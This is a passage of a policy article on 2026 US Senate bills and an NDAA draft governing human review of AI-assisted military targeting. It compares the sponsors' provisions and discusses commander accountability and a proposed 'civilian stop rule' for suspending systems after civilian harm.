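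The Senate committee's draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would set up a repository of failures and near misses, which Rocco welcomed on behalf of ARI in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. If a bad target caught by a reviewer counted as a near miss, the repository could give credit for work that normally goes unrecorded. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

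Senators also introduced six separate bills, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. The committee's draft largely follows the one by Coons and Reed.

| Sponsors | Provision most relevant to review |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Sorts AI uses by how much human judgment they need |
| Schiff | Requires records of what the software and the operator did |
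| Slotkin | Requires error rates no higher than those of trained people |
| Gillibrand | Sends uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review |
| Kelly | Requires commanders and operators to understand the system and be able to intervene |
| Kelly and Cotton | Orders a study of how AI affects military staff's performance |

Just Security notes that the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. A cell could keep perfect records, train everyone and still allow only 20 seconds per target. If the records included review times, an investigator could at least discover this.

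Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* goes furthest in assigning blame. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. This would put some of the blame for a wrongful approval on someone who can change the tempo, instead of leaving it all with the last reviewer. But a commander accountable for thousands of strikes can't read every target file. The bill also covers AI only in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it is unclear whether Maven would count.

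Hudson wants Congress to go further with a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. The Pentagon would also have to publicly explain the system's role. After Minab, such a rule would have penalized commanders for a serious error by slowing the tempo of their operations, which they care about.

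A rule that suspends a targeting system when there is credible evidence against it would give the military a strong reason not to find the evidence credible. In the war against Islamic State, units often assessed their own strikes. Somebody outside the command that uses the system would therefore have to decide whether to suspend it. Commanders could fairly object if a suspension took away software that also protects their troops, so the rule could exempt urgent defense and apply only to planned strikes.
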